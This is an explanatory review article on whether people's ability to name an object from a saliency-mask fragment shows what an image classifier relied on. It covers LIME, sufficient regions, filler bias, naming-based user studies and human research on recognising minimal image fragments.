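# Naming an object from a minimal explanation: what it shows about an image classifier's decision

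## What is a minimal explanation, and what would it mean for it to carry a decision?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Many classifiers learn their labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "Labrador" and "acoustic guitar". The scores usually behave like probabilities, lying between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1. The label with the highest score is the predicted label, which can differ from the true label, what the picture actually shows. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports that when Google's Inception network was given a picture of an acoustic guitar, its top scores were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador".

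A classifier of this kind computes its scores from millions of numerical parameters, and reading them gives little idea of why one label scored highest. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, without changing the model. For images, the explanation is often a saliency mask, which leaves visible the regions that the method rates as important to the output and hides the rest. A minimal explanation is a saliency mask reduced to the smallest regions that the method rates as supporting the label. For the misread guitar, the revealing region was the fretboard.

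Such fragments are easy to take in. In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) argued from a pilot study, in which people named objects from fragments, that an explanation can be very small "while retaining the essence of a decision". Whether that is right depends on what "essence" means and how a method finds the fragments.

### How LIME makes a mask

The machine-made fragments in the pilot came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME treats the classifier as a black box, feeding in images and reading the scores that come out. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps with the software's default settings.

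1. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, known as superpixels, typically about 100 of them.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, the equivalent of a coin toss decides for every patch whether it stays or disappears under a flat fill of its own average colour.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the label in question.
4. It fits a linear model to the results. Each patch gets a weight, chosen so that the weights of the visible patches add up to roughly the recorded score. Copies that keep more of the original photograph count for more in the fit.
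5. It displays the patches with the largest positive weights, usually five.

The 2016 version differs slightly. It greys patches out and uses Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most weights to zero, to select a small number of patches (ten for the guitar). The linear model then gives weights only to those patches.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if all the copies count equally, a patch's weight approaches twice the difference between the average score over copies in which the patch is visible and the average score over all copies. So the weight is an average effect across many half-hidden pictures. LIME never runs the classifier on the displayed patches alone.

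That omission matters when patches work in combination. One of the toy models that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over *p* patches, each correctly gets a positive weight of about 1/2^(*p*−1). But if *p* is six and the software shows only the top five, the model outputs 0 when the sixth is blacked out. The five patches shown are all relevant, but together they don't reproduce the output. Ribeiro and colleagues warned more generally that if a classifier is highly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the image, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation of it.

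### Sufficient regions

A stricter approach builds the reproduction of the output into the definition. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed one that applies to text and genetic data as well as images. Write f_c(x) for the score that the classifier gives to label c on image x. For a set S of pixels, let x_S be a copy of the image in which the pixels in S keep their values and every other pixel takes a filler value. Fix a threshold τ, say 0.9. The method then looks for a smallest set S such that

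f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

Any region that meets this condition is a sufficient region, whether or not it is the smallest.

Finding the smallest set of pixels that keeps the score at or above the threshold τ is infeasible, since a 224 by 224 pixel image has 2^50,176 subsets. Carter and colleagues instead hide the pixel whose loss lowers the score least, repeat until no pixels are left, and then restore pixels in reverse order until the score reaches τ. Hiding any one pixel in the resulting set takes the score below τ, but the search may have missed a smaller set.

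Researchers do not agree on the threshold. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) requires at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image. Other work only needs the predicted label to keep the highest score, which can be a much weaker condition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that a standard network labels "washbasin" with a score of 0.6. The minimal set of pixels that keeps "washbasin" in first place scores 0.04, which can be the highest score because the total is split among 1,000 labels.

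*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adapts delta debugging, a technique programmers use to reduce a crashing input to the part that causes the crash. It searches over units inside the classifier instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small squares, they are the tokens that represent those squares. The algorithm splits the units into halves, sets one half to zero and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. If it does, the algorithm discards that half. If neither half can be discarded, it splits the units into smaller groups. In the paper's example, only units 2 and 4 out of eight matter. The search discards 5 to 8, then 1, then 3, and stops there because zeroing either remaining unit changes the label.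 The saliency map is a weighted sum of the remaining units, enlarged to the size of the photograph.

DD-CAM's guarantee therefore applies to units and doesn't automatically extend to pixels. The units are near the end of the network, where each can carry information from well outside its own location in the picture, so a bright area on the map need not satisfy the inequality above. Khadka and colleagues tested the maps separately by replacing the input with them, and found average drops in confidence of 0.08 to 0.16 across three families of models.

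*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAMS, a method that gives each pixel a visibility between 0 and 1. It adjusts all of these values together over hundreds or thousands of small steps, to keep the model's output on the masked image close to its output on the original while leaving as little as possible visible. Most values end up near 0 or 1. Keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest gave an average score for the target label of 0.74 on one vision transformer and 0.76 on another, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for the best competing method.

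### Why the filler matters

The notation x_S doesn't show that whatever replaces the hidden pixels is also picture content. Most classifiers need a value for every pixel, and no value means "nothing here". *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green fill, which can act as evidence of grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

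The effect can outweigh the content of the photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm picture and ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the result. The network labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and it was wrong whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or randomly selected. They also ran LIME on the same network with eight different fill colours. The top patches under one colour matched those under another barely more often than randomly chosen patches would have.

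A better filler is hard to find. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether common fillers remove information without pushing the image too far from the kind of picture the model was trained on. None did both. With most of them, the model confidently assigned a label to an image made only of filler. The paper proposes a filler computed for the particular model, which improves the trade-off. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews other remedies and their drawbacks. Software that paints in realistic content can introduce artefacts, and anyone who can only query the model over the internet cannot retrain it on masked images.

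Vision transformers partly avoid this problem because they can process an image with some of its squares missing. Jain and colleagues found that dropping squares largely removed the bias. DD-CAM sets internal units to zero instead of choosing a colour. SEAMS makes its filler from a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same photograph, so Trędowicz and colleagues describe their regions as sufficient only together with that filler.

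The same caution applies to every sufficient region. It matters in studies with people because a volunteer who looks at a fragment on white paper sees a different image from x_S, the one on which the method measured the score.

### Three claims about a kettle

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a kettle on a hob a score of 0.93 for "kettle". (The numbers in this example are invented.) Someone covers everything except the spout and the handle with mid-grey, and the score is 0.91. The spout alone scores 0.40 and the handle alone 0.35, so with τ at 0.90 the pair is a sufficient region and neither part can go. A volunteer who has never seen the photograph looks at the spout and handle and says "kettle". It is tempting to conclude that the explanation has captured why the model chose its label. That conclusion runs together three claims:

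- *Sufficiency*: the spout and handle are enough for the model to give the label.
- *Reliance*: the spout and handle are what the model relied on in the full photograph.
- *Recognisability*: a person can name the object from the spout and handle.

The score of 0.91 shows that the spout and handle are sufficient with this filler, but not whether the model relied on them in the original image. One could learn more by hiding only the spout and handle. If the score then falls to 0.05, the model needed them. If it stays at 0.90, the body, lid and hob are also sufficient, and neither test shows which parts produced the original 0.93.

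Real photographs often behave in the second way. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a search of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 49 squares. About 30% had more than one minimal sufficient region, even though two regions were counted separately only if they shared at most one square. This is a problem for the usual argument that a model relies on a region that is sufficient for its decision. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) gives that argument: if a classifier is as confident on part of an image as on the whole, the rest may add little to the decision. By that reasoning, the body of the kettle is superfluous because the spout and handle are sufficient, but the spout and handle are also superfluous because the body is sufficient. These conclusions can't both describe what the model relied on.

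Pixels outside a sufficient region can also count against the label that region produces. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a network labels "ladybug", as it does the full photograph. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Adding the rest of the photograph restores "ladybug", so the full decision involved much that the minimal set leaves out. In the washbasin picture, recovering the original confidence took 82% of the image. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) computed minimal sets for 15 classifiers, with average sizes from 5% to 25% of the image. They explicitly do not claim that such a set is the only information the model used.

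Recognisability can be present or absent whether or not the other two claims hold. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a classifier was over 90% confident of "seal" on a scrap of face and whiskers that they thought a person would struggle to recognise. A volunteer could also name the kettle from its lid and body even though the model scores them at 0.10. The result also depends on which label counts as correct. If the model had labelled the photograph "teapot", a volunteer who said "kettle" would have given the true label but not the predicted one, which the explanation was meant to account for.

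Sufficiency and reliance both concern the model. Reliance is the core of what researchers call fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. Recognisability is how easily people can name the object from what is visible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a similar distinction between faithfulness to a model's reasoning and plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. Recognisability is narrower than plausibility. Someone can name a kettle from its spout without being persuaded that the spout explains the model's label.

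Anyone who can run the classifier can check sufficiency directly by running it once on the masked image. Reliance takes more work to check, but the method is still to change the image and record what the model does. A naming test records only what people do, so it supports a claim of sufficiency or reliance only if there is reason to think that a region from which people can name the kettle is also enough for the classifier, or is the region it used.

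## Which studies treat naming as evidence, and what did they find?

The argument that a nameable fragment keeps the essence of a decision comes from the pilot that Schuessler and Weiß ran at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They photographed seven everyday objects and made two cut-outs of each, 14 in all. For the first, Inception v3 labelled the photograph and LIME picked out the regions that supported the label. For the second, volunteers from the institute, four in total, labelled the photograph and circled the regions that mattered most to them. If unsure, they were told to look for regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. The researchers printed both kinds on paper, cut them out and smoothed the edges by hand.

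The two kinds of cut-out often looked quite different. Schuessler and Weiß give the example of a digital watch that both a volunteer and the network labelled "clock". The volunteer circled the large digits showing the time, 11:48, while LIME's region covered the seconds and ran down towards the date.

Twenty researchers from several disciplines then took part in two stages. In the first, each saw one cut-out of each object, chosen at random from the human's and LIME's, and said what the object was, how hard it was to identify, and whether a human or an algorithm had made the cut-out. In the second, they saw the original photographs with both cut-outs, guessed again which one a human had made, and rated how much they would trust the classifier with similar objects in future. Handing in the questionnaire was optional, and 15 people did so.

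Participants named the object from 75.64% of the cut-outs made for the right label, but from 18.52% of those made for a wrong one. On a five-point scale, they rated the right-label cut-outs much easier (2.66 against 4.70). The naming rate did not differ significantly between cut-outs whose regions LIME had chosen (62.75%) and those whose regions volunteers had chosen (59.25%). Participants could barely tell LIME's cut-outs from the volunteers' at first (57.45% correct), but did much better when they could see both versions and the photograph (82.52%).

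Trust ratings averaged 3.89 for right-label cut-outs and 2.17 for wrong-label ones, but the researchers had marked the wrong-label cut-outs as such before asking, so participants knew which ones came from mistakes. Human-made cut-outs averaged 3.83, 28% higher than LIME's 2.99. The abstract gives the human advantage as 79%, which seems to come from the comparison of right and wrong labels, since 3.89 is 79% higher than 2.17.

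### How many answers lie behind the percentages

Schuessler and Weiß give percentages without counts, but the counts can be worked out. Fifteen people saw seven cut-outs each, which gives 105 answers. The only fraction with a denominator of 105 or less that rounds to 75.64% is 59 out of 78. That leaves 27 answers, and 5 out of 27 is 18.52%. The split by who made the cut-outs also fits, with 32 out of 51 correct for LIME and 32 out of 54 for the volunteers. Both splits give a total of 64 correct answers out of 105.

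Volunteers, as well as Inception, gave some of the wrong labels. Participants gave 22 incorrect answers to wrong-label cut-outs but only 19 to LIME's cut-outs in total, so at least three of the 22 were for cut-outs made by people. One likely example is a bottle opener that doubles as a key, which one volunteer labelled a key.

If all 105 answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 65–84% for right-label cut-outs and 8–37% for wrong-label ones. These intervals are too narrow because each person gave seven answers, and someone who is good at the task does well on several of them. Each cut-out also drew only seven or eight answers on average, so the 27 wrong-label answers probably came from three or four cut-outs. One unusually revealing cut-out could change the wrong-label rate a lot.

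Suppose, for a rough calculation, that answers to the same cut-out have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). With seven answers per cut-out, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8. The intervals widen to about 57–88% and 5–50%, before allowing for differences between people. The published test, F(1,105) = 40.14, has the same weakness. Its 105 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation. With the 15 participants as the unit, there would be 14. The gap between right and wrong labels is wide enough that a better analysis would probably still find it, though its size is uncertain.

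### From naming to "essence"

Schuessler and Weiß's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. If a cut-out selects regions in a way that people can understand, it reduces the image to its essential parts.
2. If it does that, and the label is right, people should be able to name the object.
3. People usually named the object from right-label cut-outs and seldom from wrong-label ones.
4. So right-label cut-outs usually keep the essential parts, and with them the essence of the decision.

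The steps do not amount to a proof, because step 4 relies on the converse of step 2, that naming implies the essential parts are present. Naming could still be good evidence if people were rarely able to name an object from fragments that lack its essential parts. Testing this would require a control mask, such as one showing an equally large piece of the same photograph chosen without regard to the classifier's decision, but the pilot had none. If people can recognise a digital watch from almost any piece of its display, their success with LIME's piece is weak evidence about LIME.

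Step 4 also moves from the image to the decision. In the first three steps, the essential parts are those a person needs to recognise the object, whereas the essence of the decision concerns what Inception used. Nobody consulted a classifier when making the pilot's human cut-outs, so they could match Inception's reasons only by coincidence. Yet participants named objects from them about as often as from LIME's, even though the two kinds showed considerably different regions. A high naming rate therefore can't establish that a cut-out preserves what the model relied on.

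Schuessler and Weiß do not report the naming rate for LIME's right-label cut-outs alone, which the argument needs. Their figure of 75.64% pools LIME's cut-outs with the volunteers'. LIME's outlines were also smoothed by hand, so participants did not judge the outlines that LIME produced.

The pilot counted only the object's true label as correct, which causes a different problem for the wrong-label cut-outs. If Inception had misclassified one of the objects as a stapler, a participant who answered "stapler" would have understood the explanation and still been marked wrong. The published results don't show whether the 22 incorrect answers matched the wrong labels or were bad guesses, so it is unclear whether the cut-outs conveyed Inception's mistakes well or not at all.

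The paper lists no answer options, and an illustration of the procedure shows a participant answering "That's a clock", which suggests that people answered in their own words. It isn't clear whether they knew what sort of objects to expect, or whether "watch" would have counted as correct for "clock". Both would affect how often a guess succeeds.

The comparison with wrong labels provides a partial control. The same people saw both sorts of cut-out under the same conditions, and their success rate was 57 percentage points lower when the label was wrong. So they could not name just any fragment, and lucky guessing alone is unlikely to explain the result, since whatever they knew about the possible answers applied to both sorts. But the two sorts came from different photographs, and an odd or ambiguous object is both more likely to get a wrong label and harder to name from a fragment. Cutting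 two pieces from the same photograph, one for the right label and one for a wrong label, would have removed this problem.

Schuessler and Weiß acknowledged many of the study's limits. They called it a pilot and planned to repeat it without a convenience sample, with better separation of the factors and better-shaped cut-outs. They also proposed comparing explanations with placebo explanations and with plain statistics on the model's performance. They noted that different networks produce different cut-outs, and that a cut-out doesn't show why the model rejected other labels. It also can't show how regions relate to one another. The volunteer who saw a key in the bottle opener circled almost the whole object, because the arrangement of the parts was what mattered.

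Schuessler and Weiß later used a different kind of test. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), their team asked 240 people which attributes of computer-generated animals a classifier relied on. The team knew the right answers because they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier. They criticised earlier studies that had tested only whether people could make sense of an explanation, for example by recognising that a series of images varied a person's smile. Such tasks, they wrote, "cannot measure any insights the users gained about the model". They did not mention the 2019 pilot there, but the criticism also applies to naming an object from a cut-out.

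### Naming on a larger scale

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, used naming to rank explanation methods. They adapted Peek-a-boom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an explanation method replaces the first player. It ranks the pixels by importance, and a crowd worker first sees the top 5%. The worker chooses from the correct label, several random wrong labels and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", more pixels appear.

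About 3,200 workers took part, and the study used 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. Lu and colleagues compared four explanation methods for a ResNet-50, along with a baseline that ranked pixels at random. They scored each by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image shown, so early correct answers raise the score. They also ran automated tests in which a classifier replaced the workers. They gave it images that kept the highest-ranked pixels in one test and images without those pixels in another. The results for food are below, and lower scores are better in the last column.

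| Pixel ranking | People naming the food | Classifier, top pixels kept | Classifier, top pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

People did best by far with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM also led when the classifier saw only the top pixels, which is close to a test of sufficiency. But it came last in the removal test, where removing the pixels it rated most important hurt the classifier's performance less than removing random ones. For animals, people again did best with Grad-CAM (0.752, against 0.354 for random pixels), but it came fourth out of five in the removal test.

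That doesn't prove that Grad-CAM misreports the model. Lu and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels leaves small holes in the picture, which can confuse a classifier much as noise does. The other three methods may benefit from this. Still, anyone who chose a method by its naming score would have chosen one of the worst by the removal test. The study ran four automated tests, two of which also retrained the classifier, and none ranked the methods in the same order as people did.

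Lu and colleagues responded by treating the crowd's results as the ground truth and grading the automated tests by how well they agreed with them. That makes sense if the aim is to find explanations from which people can easily recognise things, but not if the aim is fidelity to how the classifier decides. In their own example, a classifier may recognise an aeroplane partly from the sky behind it. A faithful explanation would then show sky, workers would fail to name the aeroplane, and the method would score worse even though its explanation was accurate.

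Biessmann and Refiano (2021) found a similar mismatch in a smaller study of faces. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, they showed 62 people faces with between 5% and 60% of the pixels visible and asked whether the expression was happy or angry. They used three methods to choose the pixels. People consistently did best with guided backpropagation, which picks out edges, and worst with the plain gradient. When the emotion classifier received the masked faces, no method was clearly best, and the plain gradient did best in some conditions.

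### MorphoSHAP's user study

The most recent of these naming tests is in *MorphoSHAP* (September 2026), where Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi describe a method that divides a picture into nested connected shapes, such as the disc of a clock face, and estimates how much each shape adds to the classifier's output. To test whether people could use the results, they compared four methods on 150 ImageNet photographs from 150 classes. Each participant saw 20 photographs, five per method, with a heatmap beside the masked image. Participants answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". Because many ImageNet labels are obscure, each came with a plainer category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)".

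The researchers kept the visible area equal. For MorphoSHAP they showed the single most important shape. For each of the other methods they showed the top pixels, up to exactly the same area. Participants named the class in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. (The last two also score regions of the image.)

Prabhakaran and colleagues report a significant effect of method on accuracy (F = 4.4, p < 0.01) and conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class. However, the test shows only that the four methods were not all equally accurate. Grad-CAM scored two points higher than MorphoSHAP, a difference well within chance if the 976 trials were evenly split, with about 244 per method. MorphoSHAP's eight-point lead over PartitionSHAP is more convincing. They also describe MorphoSHAP as the fastest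 to use, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image, but they found no significant difference in time between the methods (F = 0.4).

The main text reports 43 participants and the appendix 42, but even 43 people with 20 images each would produce only 860 trials, not the reported 976. Matching the visible area controlled only the masked image, and the heatmap next to it could have revealed more of the object's outline.

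The main text calls the task forward simulation, which normally means predicting a model's output. Participants instead chose the object's class and were not asked about the model, so this was a naming test. Someone could score high without knowing anything about how the classifier behaves.

Other results in the paper suggest that naming measures something different from both automated tests and people's preferences. One automated test adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the classifier's confidence in its label. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 on this test and Grad-CAM 0.685, yet people named objects about equally well with either. After seeing the original photograph and its label, participants chose MorphoSHAP's heatmap as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%, even though Grad-CAM had the highest naming score.

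### Asking for the model's label instead

Some studies score answers against the label that the explanation was made for, which deals with one of the pilot's problems. An early example is *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name. The researchers took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one kind in each, and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two it depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of the method, and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

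*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar test in which 200 participants had to say which of two objects in a picture the model was focusing on. Recognising something in the scene isn't enough, because both objects are there. But a participant can succeed by noticing, for example, that the highlighted area lies on a dog rather than a cat, without learning which features of the dog mattered.

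*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, June 2026) explains a classifier's prediction about a facial expression with a line drawing. The researchers showed drawings, saliency maps and photographs to 176 people for a fraction of a second and asked which of six expressions they saw. An answer was correct if it matched the classifier's label, so guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time. People did worst with saliency maps shown without the photograph. At the shortest exposure, a thirtieth of a second, they matched the label more often with SketchXplain's drawings than with the photograph.

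That is a good result for communication, but it is little evidence of fidelity. The software adjusts each sketch to match the predicted label more closely, as measured by a separate network that compares pictures with text. A sketch for "happy" therefore looks happy partly because the software used that label to adjust it. A simple outline drawing, traced from the positions of facial features without using the classifier's reasons, also beat the photograph at the shortest exposure. Zhang and colleagues call the sketches faithful to the model's input and prediction, but they also describe the sketching process as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original model, and they distinguish their task from forward simulation.

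### Is one connected shape easier to name?

Lu and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM did best with their workers because it mostly reveals connected regions, while the other methods reveal scattered pixels. This could matter because edges, curves and textures all depend on how neighbouring pixels compare. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which include 4,900 pairs of neighbours if they form a 50 by 50 square but only about 250 if they are scattered at random. The square therefore keeps far more of what a person could recognise, whether or not the classifier used it.

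This makes the random baseline in Lu and colleagues' study less informative than it looks, because it matched Grad-CAM in area but not in shape. Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from choosing a good location and partly from showing a patch instead of scattered dots. A baseline that showed a randomly placed patch would have separated these effects.

But connectedness can't be the whole explanation, because the three methods that Biessmann and Refiano compared all rank individual pixels, and people still had a clear favourite. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) compared two methods that both produce connected regions, Grad-CAM and XRAI, with exactly 5% of each photograph visible. Twenty-four people saw a label and then decided whether the fragment matched it. For offices and dining rooms, they took 1,210 milliseconds on average with XRAI's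 regions and 938 with Grad-CAM's. For lighthouses and windmills, the two methods were about equally fast. So the content of a region also matters, more for some kinds of picture than for others.

The MorphoSHAP study comes closest to a direct comparison, since it tested one connected shape against equal areas of top-ranked pixels. But the methods also chose different parts of the photograph, and Grad-CAM's top pixels tend to form patches anyway. None of these studies compared a connected mask with a scattered one that had the same area and received the same score from the classifier. It therefore remains possible that a method might do better on a naming test simply by blurring its map before picking the top pixels, which would merge stray dots into more recognisable patches without making the map more accurate about the model.

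## How little of an object do people need to see to name it?

A naming test is informative about an explanation only if people would do worse with other fragments of the same picture. Research on human vision gives some idea of how well people can name objects from fragments that nobody chose for their importance.

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, made 40 versions of each of 325 pictures of objects, with only randomly chosen parts visible. People saw a picture for between 25 and 150 milliseconds and said whether it showed an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was. They also did well with fragments of unfamiliar shapes, so long experience with the objects can't fully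 explain their accuracy.

"Animal" is an easier answer than "Labrador", so these figures don't apply directly to tests that ask for an exact name. But they show that people can answer correctly from a randomly chosen fragment.

### Completing what is hidden

People rarely see whole objects, since a table hides most of a chair and a hand hides most of a cup. The visual system compensates through amodal completion, which *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects* describes as filling in hidden contours, surfaces and patterns.

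The visible part of an object often allows more than one completion. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* uses an octagon partly hidden behind a circle. Extending the visible edges until they meet produces a shape with one axis of symmetry, while continuing the overall pattern produces a regular octagon, which has eight. The experiments first show people the partly covered shape, then measure how quickly and accurately they respond to each of the two complete shapes. This gives evidence of which completion people made without asking them to describe it.

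Tang and colleagues found that people recognised objects better when a black surface visibly covered the missing parts than when the parts were just missing. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) propose that once viewers have recognised the covering object, they can attribute the odd outline to it and needn't look for a strange object that would fit.

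To test this, they showed people a single object, then a picture in which one object partly hid another, and asked for the category of the hidden one. People were right in 76.5% of trials when the single object was the one doing the hiding, and in 72.5% when it was a random object. They also answered slightly faster when they had already seen the hiding object (0.935 seconds against 0.974). The difference in accuracy appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion, but it is only four points, and just 41 of 182 online participants passed the quality checks. Every trial had a preview, so some of the difference may come from random objects distracting people.

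The paper cut-outs in Schuessler and Weiß's pilot had no visible cover around them, so viewers could easily mistake the edge of the paper for the edge of the object. The same region might have been easier to name through a hole in a sheet of card, even though the classifier and LIME's choice of region would be the same. A naming rate therefore depends partly on how researchers display the mask.

### Minimal recognisable images

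*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) reports the most thorough search for the smallest image fragments from which people can name an object. The researchers started with ten greyscale images, each showing an object from a different class, such as a horse, a ship or a pair of glasses. They cut patches from each image and showed them online to people, who could look for as long as they liked.

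If at least half the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions of it, some by cropping and some by lowering the resolution, and showed these to other people. They repeated this with every reduced version that passed. The search stopped when a patch passed but none of its five reduced versions did. Ullman and colleagues call such a patch a minimal recognisable configuration, or MIRC, and report that changing the 50% threshold has little effect on the results. About 14,000 people took part, and the search covered 3,553 patches. Each person saw only one patch from each image, so nobody could use one piece of an object to recognise another.

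Recognition dropped abruptly at the end of the search. For each minimal patch, Ullman and colleagues took the largest difference between its recognition rate and those of its five reduced versions, and these differences averaged 0.57. Ullman's lecture slides, *Minimal Images Class*, include examples where the rate fell from 0.93 to 0.03, from 0.79 to 0 and from 0.88 to 0.14 when the patch was reduced, although the two pictures in each pair look very similar.

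Choosing the largest of five measured drops slightly exaggerates the average drop. If everyone saw a patch from all ten images, each patch received about 39 answers on average, which gives a standard error of up to eight percentage points. If all five reduced versions were equally hard, the largest measured drop would exceed the typical one by eight or nine points by chance, a small part of the 57-point average.

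A small change in a saliency mask can therefore decide whether people name the object, whatever the model does. Suppose a method shows the spout and handle of the kettle from the earlier example, and 80% of people name it. A slightly different setting trims the handle. The classifier's score might go from 0.91 to 0.90 while the naming rate falls to 20%. (These numbers are invented, but Ullman's pairs include larger drops.) The method's fidelity would be unchanged. The classifier's score also might not collapse at the same point as the naming rate. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports a drop in recognition of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models that Ullman's team tested on the same crops. Other researchers have since run the search with a machine in place of the human viewers.

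In a study with hundreds of photographs, such accidents should roughly even out, unless one method regularly cuts closer than another. The pilot had only 14 cut-outs, so a few millimetres of paper could have noticeably changed the naming rates.

The search also found many minimal patches for every object, 16.9 on average. Although each contains almost nothing superfluous, together they cover the object many times over. So even an explanation that only just lets people name the object may be one of more than a dozen that would have worked equally well. This may be why people in the pilot did about as well with the volunteers' cut-outs as with LIME's.

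Ullman used only ten images, all grey and coarse. Colour and fine detail would presumably let people recognise smaller pieces, but there is no obvious reason why they would make recognition fail gradually.

### Recognition can take seconds

People recognise a complete object very quickly but need longer for a minimal patch. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed ten minimal patches from the earlier search to 332 students. Each student saw all ten patches under one of nine viewing conditions and had unlimited time to answer. In half of the timed conditions, a scrambled version of the patch appeared immediately afterwards for 50 milliseconds. This technique, called backward masking, is meant to stop the visual system from processing the image after it disappears. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

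| Viewing time | With backward masking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 45 |
| 0.5 seconds | 45 | 48 |
| 1 second | 50 | 59 |
| 2 seconds | 60 | 59 |
| Unlimited | not tested | 69 |

Another 113 students saw either the complete objects or patches slightly larger than the minimal ones. They named 73% of the complete objects after 50 milliseconds with masking, about as many as other students named from minimal patches with unlimited time. People named the object in 93% of the slightly larger patches with unlimited time, but in only 34% after 200 milliseconds with masking.

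People also needed much longer to recognize some objects than others. With masking, recognition of the car patch rose from 31% at 0.2 seconds to 94% at one second. Recognition of the ship was still 22% at two seconds and reached 54% only with unlimited viewing time. A time limit can therefore change which fragments seem recognizable.

Benoni and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to compare the parts inside the patch with a remembered model of the object. They thought eye movements were unlikely to be the reason, because the patches were small and in the centre of view. But Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar argued in 2021 that eye movements, together with the retina's response to them, can account for how people perceive these patches. Either way, a low naming rate after a glimpse as short as those in the SketchXplain study doesn't mean that people would fail to name the object if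 they had time to study the explanation, as a real user would.

The figures also depend on how answers are scored. Benoni and colleagues accepted "bee" but not "spider" for the fly, based on distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They also accepted correct names for visible parts, such as "wheel" for the bicycle and "tie" for the suit. A stricter rule would have lowered every figure in the table without any change in what people saw.

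### The parts people rely on

Some parts of an object help people name it more than others. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* gives the example of a hammer. The metal head alone should bring a hammer to mind much more readily than the handle alone, which could belong to many tools. Psychologists call parts like the head diagnostic.

Irving Biederman's influential 1987 theory, recognition-by-components, holds that people recognise objects from a small set of simple solid shapes, called geons, and their arrangement. A mug, for example, is roughly a cylinder with a curved tube on its side. Kubilius, Sleurs and Wagemans (2017) explain in *Sensitivity to Nonaccidental Configurations of Two-Line Stimuli* that geons are useful because some features of their outlines stay the same when the viewpoint changes. A straight edge looks straight from nearly every angle, and edges that meet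 at a corner still meet. In their experiment, which used only pairs of lines, people spotted an odd pair faster if it differed from the rest in such a feature. On this account, people should find it easier to name a mug from a mask that shows where its edges meet than from one that shows an equal area of plain glaze.

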